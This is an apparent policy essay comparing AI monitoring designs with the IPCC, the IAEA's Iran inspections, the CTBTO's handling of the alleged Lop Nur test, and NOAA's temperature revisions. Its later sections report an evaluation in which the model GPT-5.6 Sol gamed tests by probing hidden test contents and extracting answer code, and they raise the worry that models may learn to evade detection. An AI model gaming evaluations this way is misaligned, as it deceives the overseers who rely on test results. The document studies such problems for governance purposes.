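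The Berlin case partly supports them. Delegates removed the charts from the summary but could not remove the figures from the underlying databases and studies. Five days after the meeting, the blog Stochastic Trend (2014) published an overview of the deleted charts, some of which had stayed in the report's technical summary. In its record of the session, the IPCC mentioned changes to the longer report to match the approved summary. But the income groups remained in the longer report, and the IPCC noted that Saudi Arabia lodged a formal reservation about them.

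The deleted material lost attention and official standing. The Center for American Progress, a Washington research group, observed that the information remained in the 16 chapters but that the summary is the most visible part of the report. The governments had approved the summary without the missing charts, so nobody could present those charts in the negotiations as agreed by all, and the comparison lost much of its political use.

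The timetable dispute was similarly contained and did not delay the European Union's temperature figure for September. On 12 October 2026, the day the Addis Ababa meeting opened, the EU's climate service reported that the month had been 1.63 °C warmer than pre-industrial times, according to Hindustan Times. But governments cannot learn from a temperature which coastal defences work or how cheaply they could cut emissions, and those are the subjects of the two reports that eight countries wanted to postpone until 2029.

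Delay would do more harm with AI. If the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, then after a year's delay the systems could handle tasks three to eight times as long as those the panel had assessed. The data would still be available, but the panel's judgement might come too late to inform decisions about whether to release a model.

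Syria fits the defenders' answer least well during the dispute, which spread from the body that named culprits to the fact-finding mission. It fits best in the end, because the mission's evidence on Douma survived. In June 2018 the OPCW's members had voted, by 82 to 24, to let the organisation itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its new team concluded in January 2023 that the Syrian air force had carried out the Douma attack. The loss of the joint body had delayed a verdict by years but had not prevented it.

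The defenders' answer depends on a public record that does not yet exist for AI. If a government or company discredited the UN AI Panel, a rival group would have no independent archive of incidents and test results. To reassess the Hugging Face breach, it would have to rely largely on what OpenAI, the reviewers OpenAI chose, and Hugging Face had decided to publish.

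## Two alternatives to the split

AI monitoring could also work without the split. One institution could both collect the data and assess them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. Or it could only collect the data and send them to governments, which would each draw their own conclusions, as happens with the organisation that monitors for nuclear tests. Both arrangements have operated for decades but have recently come under severe strain.

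### One body that gathers and judges

Under the two charters sketched earlier, a panel that noticed a gap in the AI data could only request a new measurement, and the data body could refuse. In a combined body, the people who notice the gap can have colleagues collect the missing data.

The IAEA has agreements with more than 180 states that let it check whether they are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each state declares its material. Inspectors then count and weigh it, check seals and cameras, and wipe surfaces with cotton cloths that laboratories examine for traces of uranium. The secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, compares the results with the declaration and with other evidence, such as satellite images. It draws a conclusion about each state every year and asks the state for an explanation when it finds an inconsistency. If the explanation is inadequate, the Director General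 reports to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board can find, by majority vote, that the state has not complied with its agreement, and can report it to the UN Security Council.

Inspectors and analysts therefore work for the same Director General, while governments make the final decision. This is close to what the Red Book recommended for assessment and management.

The Iran case shows how an assessor can seek missing evidence. In early 2020 the secretariat wanted samples from two places where it suspected past nuclear work that Iran had not declared, but Iran refused. In June the Board called on Iran to cooperate, and by the end of September inspectors had their samples, which contained particles of processed uranium. The secretariat knew which samples it needed because it had already begun to assess the case.

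A combined body can also be quick. In January 2023 inspectors took swabs at Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant where Iran had declared enrichment up to 60%. Some particles were enriched to 83.7%, close to weapons grade. The agency reported this to the Board about five weeks later and asked Iran to explain. By the end of May, it had no further questions about the particles. Two separate institutions would have needed at least one formal exchange of requests and replies to do the same.

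The last advantage of a single institution is that it cannot blame another for its failures, whereas a separate AI data body and AI panel could blame each other if they missed a danger. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme that years of routine IAEA inspections had missed. The agency could not say that someone else had supplied poor data or misread good data. Its members responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, under which states declare more and inspectors may visit more places.

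If a combined AI body suspected that agents were hiding their actions from testers, it could design a test, run it, interpret the result and change the test the following week. National AI safety institutes already work this way on a small scale. But a body with such freedom might look only where it expects danger. A data supplier that fears the body's risk assessment can also deny access to the staff who take the measurements.

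### Iran in 2025

Iran had cut back the inspectors' access well before 2025. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it had accepted extra cameras and the wider access set out in the Additional Protocol. It withdrew these concessions in February 2021, almost three years after the United States left the deal.

On 31 May 2025 Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, sent the Board a report on places that Iran had never declared. The secretariat concluded that three of them had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that Iran ran in secret until the early 2000s. On 12 June the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance, the Board's first such finding against Iran since 2005.

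Israel attacked Iran the next day. The United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. On 25 June Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. The president put the law into force on 2 July, and the agency's remaining inspectors left on 4 July.

The first bombs fell less than a day after the vote, so nobody can observe what effect the finding would have had on its own. Iran's reactions to other Board decisions give some idea.

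| Event | What Iran did next |
|---|---|
| The Board finds non-compliance in September 2005 and reports Iran to the Security Council in February 2006 | Stops applying the Additional Protocol but keeps admitting routine inspections |
| The Board criticises Iran in June 2022 for failing to explain uranium traces | Takes down 27 cameras |
| The Board finds non-compliance on 12 June 2025 | Announces a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at Fordow |
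| Israel and the United States bomb Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025 | Suspends cooperation, after which the inspectors leave |
| The Board demands an account of the enriched uranium on 20 November 2025 | Ends an agreement, made in Cairo that September, on resuming inspections |

The best comparison is 2005 and 2006, when the Board made the same finding and nobody attacked. Iran then took away only part of the inspectors' access. On that evidence, the finding of June 2025 alone would probably have led Iran to restrict some access, but the strikes explain most of what the agency lost. The law of July 2025 supports this reading, because it made the inspectors' return depend on the safety of Iran's nuclear sites and scientists, a demand prompted by the bombing rather than the Board's vote. The bombing also left buildings that inspectors could not safely enter even with Iran's consent.

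Iranian officials did link the finding to the attack, and accused Grossi of helping to bring it about. The evidence for that is weak. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, and Grossi said that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Still, a government that sees bombing begin within a day of a vote has reason to distrust the next inspector. It might also distrust a body that only collects data, since an attacker could use that body's maps and inventories just as well.

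The agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the strikes began. With further enrichment, that would be enough for roughly ten bombs. Inspectors returned in August to the Bushehr power station and later to other undamaged sites. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had still not entered the bombed sites and could no longer verify the stockpile. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Rudaw reported that fears of a secret Iranian nuclear test were high in April.

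Placing the assessors in another institution might have spared the IAEA the smaller reprisals, such as the loss of the cameras in 2022, but it probably would not have prevented the suspension of July 2025. The smaller reprisals are more relevant to AI. A company might refuse to show its next model to testers whose last report embarrassed it, whereas anyone bombing a laboratory over a risk finding is unlikely. Where access is voluntary, the company could legally refuse.

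### A data body without an assessor

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. Its organisation, the CTBTO, runs a network of monitoring stations that record tremors in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Of the network's 337 planned facilities, 307 are certified.

The CTBTO's data centre works out which signals from different stations come from the same event, and sends member states the raw data and a series of reports. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* gives the schedule for the reports.

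| Report | When it reaches states | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| First event list | 1 hour after the event | Automatic analysis of the main seismic and underwater stations |
| Second event list | 4 hours | Extra seismic stations and sound in the air |
| Third event list | 6 hours | Any data that arrived later |
| Reviewed Event Bulletin | Within 2 days | Analysts' corrections to the automatic lists |
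| Reviewed Radionuclide Report | About 3 days after a station collects its air sample | Analysts' check of radioactive traces |

Wind may take days or weeks to carry radioactive traces to a station, so the last report can come long after the others. It is often decisive, because tremors and sound can suggest an explosion but cannot reliably show that it was nuclear. Analysts use weather data to estimate where the particles came from.

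Besides storing data, the data centre estimates where and when an event happened and how large it was, and it helps to sort natural events from those that people may have caused. It doesn't decide whether a country has tested a bomb. Under the treaty's protocol, final judgements on the nature of an event "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties". *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) cites this provision as paragraph 18 of the protocol's first part and adds that the treaty has no procedure for calculating how powerful an explosion was.

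A government needs experts to exercise this right. The CTBTO encourages each member to set up a national data centre, often at an earthquake institute or a radiation agency. The CTBTO trains the centre's staff and gives them a software package called "NDC in a box".

The treaty has not entered into force because it still needs ratification by nine of the 44 required states, including the United States, China, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification. If it did enter into force, the organisation would gain an Executive Council of 51 states, a political body. The council would consider any member's concern about a breach and could act on it by a two-thirds majority, according to the text in Nuke Watch's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*. The treaty also allows for a Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts but does not require one.

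### The Lop Nur dispute

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the energy reaches the surrounding rock. The United States had expressed concern about Chinese activities since 2019, but according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was its first direct accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty.

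Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, replied the same day in a statement from the CTBTO (2026). He said its network had detected no event on that date consistent with a nuclear weapon test, and that more detailed analyses had not changed this. He also said the network's detection limit is a nuclear explosion equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

China called the accusation completely groundless on 11 February and said that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries.

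The United States gave details on 17 February, when Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said that a CTBTO station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from Lop Nur, China's main test site, about 720 kilometres away. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Yeaw saw very little possibility that the tremor was anything but "a singular explosion". He would not tell NPR whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic data.

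Floyd issued a second statement through the CTBTO that day. The network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC on 22 June 2020. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, so nobody could determine their cause with confidence from these data alone.

Osugi finds it unclear why Floyd did not mention the two events until 11 days after his first statement. The most likely reason is that Yeaw had now named a time, so the analysts knew where to look, though Osugi also raises the possibility of contact between Washington and the CTBTO. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because data that cannot show what caused the tremors also cannot show that they were inconsistent with a small nuclear test. The second statement kept to what the readings could support, but the first was in effect a risk assessment, made under pressure from journalists by a data body that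 is supposed to leave such judgements to states.

### What outside experts made of the signal

Seismologists can often distinguish an explosion from an earthquake by comparing compressional and shear waves. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, which produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault and produces stronger shear waves. NORSAR, a Norwegian research foundation that watches for nuclear tests, found strong compressional waves in the signal, which could fit an explosion. But earthquakes can look the same when only one good station has recorded them, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

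Other experts also thought the shaking could have an innocent explanation. In Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), the independent analyst Christopher Wright says a chemical explosion of a few tonnes could have caused it. He sees nothing in the published signal that is unique to an explosion, to a nuclear device, or even to the Chinese test site.

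SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an August paper from a German foreign-policy institute, expresses more confidence than NORSAR, though it also describes the evidence as inconclusive. It treats the two tremors as a clue because the first could be the explosion and the second the cavity collapsing afterwards. That can happen, but two details make it doubtful here.

*That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, published by Lawyers, Guns & Money, quotes the seismologist Steven Gibbons, who examined the trace that the US government had published. He noticed another signal, from a similar direction, about ten seconds before the one that US officials had lined up with earthquake arrivals for comparison. If the later signal is the alleged explosion, the earlier one cannot be a cavity collapsing after it. Gibbons had not yet reached a conclusion.

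The other is distance. The CTBTO's approximate coordinates for the two events differ by 0.43 degrees of latitude and 0.41 degrees of longitude. At Lop Nur these come to about 48 and 34 kilometres:

distance = √(48² + 34²) ≈ 59 km

An explosion and the collapse of the cavity around it cannot be 59 kilometres apart. However, NORSAR warns that the readings give only an approximate location, so most of the gap may be error. The link with the test site is uncertain for the same reason. SWP places the event beneath the site, while Osugi calculates that the CTBTO's coordinates are well over 100 kilometres away from it.

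Estimates of the explosive power depend on decoupling. Analysts take the yield that the tremor would imply in solid rock and multiply it by the reduction they think the cavity achieved:

actual yield = apparent yield × decoupling factor

SWP reports a US estimate of 10 tonnes for the apparent yield. A 2012 report by the US National Academies, which Liang cites, gives a factor of 20 to 40 for hard rock, so the device's actual yield would have been 200 to 400 tonnes. NORSAR's wider range of 3 to 15 tonnes would put it between 60 and 600 tonnes. In salt the factor can reach 70. The geology is also in doubt, because Liang notes that China's earlier tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock, while Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, describe the site as built into a salt lake.

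SWP then argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, since permitted experiments are much weaker. This argument is circular because the yield is that large only if China decoupled the explosion, and a small earthquake or a mining blast involves no decoupling.

Other evidence has not settled the matter. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They point out that the site is large and a test might leave nothing visible on the surface. No one had announced a radioactive trace when Osugi wrote.

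Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reexamined the network's raw data. News reports gave only the date, so he searched three days of recordings from a wide area around Lop Nur. His method compares new signals with the stored waveforms of 76 earlier events, which can reveal tremors too weak for the routine analysis. The CTBTO's bulletin contained one event in the area on 22 June, which was too strong to be mistaken for a hidden test. Kitov's search produced 30 candidates over the three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Two-thirds fell between 6:00 and 15:00, which suggests mining and other industry. No analyst had yet checked the candidates. So it is not unusual for the bulletin to miss a tremor in this region.

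### Would a panel have helped?

An assessment panel could have told governments in one document which explanations the signal fitted, which it ruled out and how confident the experts were. Floyd would then have had less reason to answer for the science himself. A panel would probably also have noticed the circular argument about yield before it reached the German government. SWP advises that government to take the possibility of a test seriously.

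I doubt that it would have settled the accusation, though.

The outside seismologists already agreed that the evidence was inconclusive, and a panel of their colleagues would most likely have said the same. The seismologists lacked data. The China Earthquake Administration runs a large network of seismometers, mostly closed to foreigners, and Paul Richards of Columbia University told Science that finer readings of this kind could settle the matter. The United States may also hold unreleased intelligence. A panel could have asked both governments for their evidence and published their refusals, but it could not have forced either to hand it over.

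An earlier case suggests that researchers with good data can do much of a panel's work. After a Swedish scientist proposed that North Korea had carried out small nuclear tests in 2010, Schaff, Kim and Richards searched the recordings of a station in north-eastern China for the five days in question and did not find the signals that such tests should have produced (*Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, 2012). No international body had asked them to look. They could do so because they had recordings from a station close enough to pick up very small explosions.

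Inspectors might have achieved more at Lop Nur than a panel. If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have requested an on-site inspection in 2020, and 30 of the 51 council members would have had to approve it. Even then, a single inspection could not have covered both of the CTBTO's approximate locations, because the treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres and to 50 kilometres in any direction.

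An international assessor can matter when a powerful state makes an accusation, even if it cannot stop that state from acting. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that its inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and that documents about uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, but other governments could weigh the IAEA's finding against the American claims, and the finding turned out to be right. The IAEA could make it because its own inspectors had been to Iraq, and a panel without its own measurements would not have had that advantage.

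The United States has since put money into better detection. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise a decoupled blast, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). In August, SWP noted that the US contribution to the CTBTO for 2026 was still outstanding. If the United States improves its own methods while the shared network is short of money, other countries will find American claims even harder to check.

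### Which governments could judge AI data for themselves

An AI data body on the CTBTO's model would send test results, incident records and computing figures to every member and let them draw their own conclusions. The United States and China could do so because they have the leading developers, most of the known computing power, and specialists who test advanced models. But they would be judging their own companies, much as Washington and Beijing judged the tremors at Lop Nur with their own weapons programmes in mind. Britain has far less computing power, but its AI Security Institute has tested American models before release and could form an independent view.

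A second group of countries could interpret published records competently but would struggle to check them. Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and India all have government institutes or strong research groups that can rerun tests on models anyone may download, but they depend on the developers when a model is unreleased. The European Union is somewhat better placed as a bloc because its AI law lets officials demand information from developers of general-purpose models.

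Most other governments could do neither, including most in Africa, the Pacific islands and much of Latin America. Many of these countries have able AI researchers, some of whom sit on the UN AI Panel, but few have a public institution with the staff and computers to test an advanced model. Their governments would have the right to make the final judgement, but in practice they would be choosing whose judgement to trust.

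The CTBTO's remedy of free software and training would help less with AI. A seismic recording contains most of what a scientist needs to analyse it again, so Kitov could search for missed tremors almost six years later. To check an AI test score, a scientist needs the model, the test questions and enough computing power, and the company can withhold the model. Training would help officials understand a company's results, but not check whether they are right.

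Governments without their own experts could rely on a respected outsider, as many readers of the Lop Nur evidence relied on NORSAR. METR or the scientists behind the International AI Safety Report could play that role for AI. But NORSAR is Norway's national data centre, so it receives the network's recordings by right and didn't need permission to examine this signal. METR, by contrast, could examine the agents that broke into Hugging Face only because OpenAI invited it.

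## Where measurement ends and interpretation begins

Proposals for a separate data body assume that its staff can hand over data before anyone has to interpret it. Whether they can depends on how much work they do on the data first. A temperature reading or a test result can pass through three levels before it supports a risk finding, which is the fourth level.

| Level | In climate science | In AI testing |
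|---|---|---|
| Raw record | The temperature an observer noted at a station | The log of what a model did during one test run |
| Checked record | The same temperature, corrected for a change of thermometer | The run, marked as a success, a failure or a case of cheating |
| Indicator | The warming trend in °C per decade | The time horizon |
| Risk finding | How likely further warming is to damage harvests | How likely people are to lose control of such models |

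A cautious designer might limit the data body to raw records and leave everything else to the assessment panel. The charter sketched earlier also lets the data body produce indicators. The CTBTO's data centre does roughly the same when it estimates a tremor's location and strength.

### Why temperature records need correcting

Scientists cannot measure climate change from raw temperatures alone, because stations move and instruments change. Suppose the Nepalese weather station from the earlier example moves to a site 50 metres higher. Air is usually about 0.6 °C cooler for every 100 metres of height, so the thermometer will read about 0.3 °C lower from then on, although the climate is the same. Nearby stations that stayed put show no such drop, so scientists can use them to work out its size:

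jump = (station − neighbours, after the move) − (station − neighbours, before the move)

If the station used to be 0.5 °C warmer than the average of its neighbours and is now 0.2 °C warmer, the jump is −0.3 °C. The scientists subtract 0.3 °C from the older readings so that the whole series matches the new site. Software applies the same rule to thousands of stations, but people have to decide which neighbours to compare each station with and how large a jump must be before the software corrects it.

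A data body that published only raw readings would therefore report a cooling in Nepal that never happened. *A Vast Machine* (Edwards, 2011) explains why this problem is general. Instruments and reporting practices differ between countries and over time, so scientists have to turn patchy and noisy readings into a consistent picture of the planet. Most satellites measure radiation at the top of the atmosphere, not air temperature, so a computer model has to convert their readings.

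Climate scientists also keep re-examining how their predecessors took readings, which often leads to new corrections. Edwards, a historian of technology, calls this infrastructural inversion. He argues that, because of it, there will never be one definitive global data set. The records all show sharp warming over recent decades, but their exact values keep shifting slightly, which he calls "shimmering". He warns that, in a controversy, people can misrepresent these normal revisions as a sign that scientists don't know what they are doing.

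### The 2015 revision of the ocean record

The best-known fight over such a revision began with an apparent slowdown in global warming. In 2013 the IPCC reported that the Earth's surface had warmed only a third to a half as fast in 1998–2012 as in 1951–2012. Karl, Arguez and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Possible artifacts of data biases in the recent global surface warming hiatus* that NOAA's corrected data did not support the idea of a slowdown. Thomas Karl headed the NOAA centre that keeps the agency's climate records.

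Much of the change came from the oceans. Ships usually measure the water they take in to cool their engines, and their readings are about 0.12 °C warmer than those from floating buoys. In 1990 about 80% of measurements came from ships, and by 2015 about 80% came from buoys. A simple average would therefore have shown a cooling even if the sea had stayed at exactly the same temperature:

false cooling = rise in the buoys' share × gap between ships and buoys = 0.6 × 0.12 ≈ 0.07 °C

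NOAA added 0.12 °C to the buoy readings. Critics asked why it had raised the more accurate readings instead of lowering the ship readings, but in a simple average the trend is the same either way. The disputed correction accounted for only 0.014 of the 0.064 °C per decade that the revision added to the ocean trend for 2000–2014. The largest part, 0.030, came from the discovery that some ships still hauled up water in buckets, which tends to give readings that are too cool. Giving the buoys more weight added another 0.012.

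The table shows the global trends, for land and sea together, in °C per decade.

| Period | Old analysis | New analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2012 | 0.039 | 0.086 |
| 2000–2014 | 0.066 | 0.116 |
| 1950–1999 | 0.101 | 0.113 |
| 1880–2014 | 0.065 | 0.068 |

The warming trend for 1998–2012 more than doubled, but the difference over those 15 years is only about 0.07 °C. The trend since 1880 hardly changed. Without any corrections for changing instruments and methods, it would have been higher, at 0.085 °C per decade, so NOAA's corrections as a whole reduced the estimated warming since 1880.

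Karl's team corrected readings, recalculated an indicator and interpreted it in one paper. The interpretation was the easiest step to dispute. In November 2014 a White House adviser who had read the manuscript urged Karl to be careful about suggesting that there had been no hiatus. He preferred to say that the slowdown was much smaller than people had believed. He also advised starting the comparison in 2000, because 1998 had been unusually warm and a trend that starts in a warm year comes out lower. The numbers in the table fit both "no hiatus" and "a much smaller slowdown". A data body could have published the table and let the IPCC choose between the two descriptions.

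### The subpoena and the checks

Lamar Smith, a Republican who chaired the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to NOAA in July 2015 asking for the data, the methods and the scientists' communications about the corrections. Columbia Law School's *NOAA Refuses to Produce Internal Communications Subpoenaed by House Science Committee*, by the head of a legal defence fund for climate scientists, reports that NOAA pointed Smith to data and methods that were already public, and later sent more data and briefed his committee in person, but refused to hand over the internal communications. Smith issued a subpoena on 13 October, calling the corrections a "decision to readjust historical temperature records". NOAA refused again two weeks later.

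The agency later partly relented and produced more than 300 pages of emails and other documents, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lawmakers Expand Probe of Climate Study*. Smith then widened his request. The American Institute of Physics reports that the American Meteorological Society warned him of a "chilling effect" on science.

Publishing the data and methods did not protect NOAA, because Smith wanted evidence of the scientists' motives. The paper also made no claim about the dangers of climate change, so a data body can be attacked over an indicator even if it avoids risk findings. The timing does give some support to a narrower charter. NOAA scientists had published the new ocean corrections in the specialist *Journal of Climate* in February 2015. Smith's letter came five months later, less than six weeks after *Science* published the conclusion that there had been no slowdown.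 That conclusion may have provoked him, or he may simply have been more likely to notice a paper in *Science*.

There was also a scientific objection. *Has NOAA ‘busted’ the pause in global warming?* (2015) includes the argument that the new NOAA trend was an outlier because global measurements of the air higher up did not show the same recent warming. That was a reasonable ground for suspicion, but air several kilometres up can warm at a different rate from the sea surface.

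In *Assessing recent warming using instrumentally homogeneous sea surface temperature records* (2017), Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues built separate records from buoys, satellites and Argo floats, which are robotic instruments that drift through the oceans. Because each record used only one kind of instrument, a switch from ships to buoys could not distort it. For 1997–2015, NOAA's old record showed warming of 0.07 °C per decade, and its new one showed 0.12 °C. The new trend agreed with the buoy and satellite records, and the old one was clearly too low.

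The buoy record mainly confirms NOAA's calculations, because NOAA had used the same buoys in its revision. The satellite record is better evidence because NOAA had not used it. Two of the three Argo data sets also supported the revision over the old record, while the third was consistent with both.

Hausfather and colleagues also found that the British and Japanese records, at 0.09 and 0.08 °C per decade, had been too cool since 2003. So for a while NOAA's new ocean record disagreed with the other main ones but was closer to the truth. Comparing several groups' results will show that one differs, but someone still has to find out which is right.

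### What went wrong inside NOAA

Bates (2017), a retired NOAA scientist, reopened the dispute from the opposite side in *Climate scientists versus climate data*, where he complained that many climate scientists were unwilling to archive and document their data properly. *How a culture clash at NOAA led to a flap* (Cornwall and Voosen, 2017) reports that he objected to the Karl paper because its new land data had not passed the checks NOAA required for routine use. Bates said he was not alleging tampering. Thomas Peterson, one of Karl's co-authors, replied that full compliance would have delayed the paper by at least two years.

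Bates wanted a data body to produce fully documented records by a fixed procedure. Peterson wanted it to produce the most accurate figures available, and was frustrated that some colleagues preferred an older method because it had passed the official checks, even though they knew it was less accurate.

The Department of Commerce, NOAA's parent, asked the non-profit MITRE to investigate. The resulting report, *Assessment of National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration Scientific Integrity Policies and Procedures* (Baggeroer, Gagosian and colleagues, 2018), found no evidence that Karl's team had falsified data or that the White House had put pressure on them. But it found that NOAA had reviewed an important paper too lightly. The review, which Bates had approved, had one reviewer and took five days, while the agency's average that year was three reviewers and 31 days.

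Baggeroer and colleagues also found that NOAA had no clear rule for distinguishing research data from data for routine use. The paper also lacked a disclaimer that it gave the authors' views rather than the agency's. The Department of Commerce's *MITRE releases report examining NOAA internal policies and Karl study* (2018) quotes the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, as saying that this often led people to mistake it for a NOAA publication. An AI data body would face the same problem, since people who are good at checking test results will want to write about what the results mean. They could do so under their own names, as long as readers can tell such a paper from an official release.

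### One AI model, three time horizons

Tests of AI models raise the same difficulty, but the possible results differ much more. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard set of software tasks. The raw record is a log of what the model did in each run.

To produce a checked record, METR had to decide which runs involved cheating. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in a trial submission to find out what was in the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. But METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the count partly reflects how people wrote the tasks.

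METR then calculates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. How METR treats cheating matters a lot to this calculation. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three.

- If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 4 ÷ 10 = 40%.
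- If the tester discards those runs, it is 4 ÷ 7 ≈ 57%.
- If cheating counts as success, it is 7 ÷ 10 = 70%.

On these tasks alone, the model's time horizon would be less than eight hours under the first rule and more than eight under the other two. Sol's results varied far more.

| How METR treats cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
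| Discards the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR still reached a risk finding. It believes that Sol could not fully automate AI research and development, a step many researchers fear because AI could then improve itself without people. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An assessment panel could do the same without the data body first settling on one time horizon.

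### What a data body could publish about Sol

If the data body published only the run logs, it would stay out of the argument about cheating, but few people have the expertise to read the logs. Full publication would also reveal the tasks, so later models could learn the answers in training. The logs should instead go to qualified assessors under the restricted access described earlier, and the public should get the checked results.

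Publishing a single value would be simpler but misleading, because readers would not know that Sol's ranking depends on a rule about cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and below the newer Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

The data body should therefore publish all three values with their intervals, and list 11.3 hours first because METR's standard rule produces that value. It should add that none of the three values is robust. That is a judgement about the quality of a measurement, which the data body's staff can make without deciding whether Sol is dangerous. They should also publish how often Sol cheated.

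The panel would then have to decide what the cheating means, and METR's interpretation shows how hard that is. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated so openly, because it suggests that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A data body could report that cheating had fallen by half, but nobody could tell from that figure alone whether the models had become safer.

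### One test, two scores

The software around a model can matter as much as the rule for counting. ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the non-profit ARC Prize, is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% in one version and 99.9% in another.

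The versions used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and affects what information the model retains between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets every company's model carry forward the notes it selects. The other preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its own models.

The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other harness. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%, respectively.

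ARC Prize argues that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one compares companies' models under the same conditions, while the other shows how well a model performs with the tools its maker designed for it. Both are reasonable to measure, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in which one people used. Five weeks before Astra's launch, the company had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about an earlier dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores with the official harness. Its launch post for Astra, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents 99.9% as the test's ceiling.

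### Three remedies and their costs

A data body that publishes every variant doesn't have to choose among them, and this sometimes takes little extra work. METR's three values come from the same runs, so the extra ones took only some recalculation. Variants that need new runs cost more. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses at six reasoning settings, and its cost figures for the 12 combinations add up to about $358,500 for one model on one test.

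Readers can also mix up the variants. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had made the same comparison. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which was still a large increase. A data body that publishes variants should name one as the standard for comparisons and identify the variant wherever it gives a score.

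Fixing the method beforehand would prevent a company or a government from choosing the rule after seeing the result. But a rule only covers problems its writers expected. METR already had a standard rule for cheating, but Sol cheated so much that METR no longer trusted the result. NOAA's old ocean record also used a fixed method, which made no corrections for changing instruments after 1941. That may have seemed sensible when ships took most of the measurements, but it made the record too cool once buoys took over.

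Replacing a fixed method can take years. Baggeroer and colleagues cite an average of about 60 months for a NOAA climate record to go from the first research grant to initial routine use, and 84 months to full routine use. At the pace the UN AI Panel reports, the length of the software tasks that leading AI models can complete would double at least eight times in 60 months. An AI data body would need a faster procedure, perhaps with a provisional series that outsiders can test.

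If the panel were responsible for the indicators, the data body's work would end with the checked record, and the panel would decide whether a time horizon was worth calculating and how to treat cheating. The advantage is that the right rule can depend on the question. An estimate of how much honest software work Sol can do should count cheating as failure, though this may underrate a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly. The time horizon is of little use for studying whether agents break out of their test environments, and researchers with that question should look at the cheating itself.

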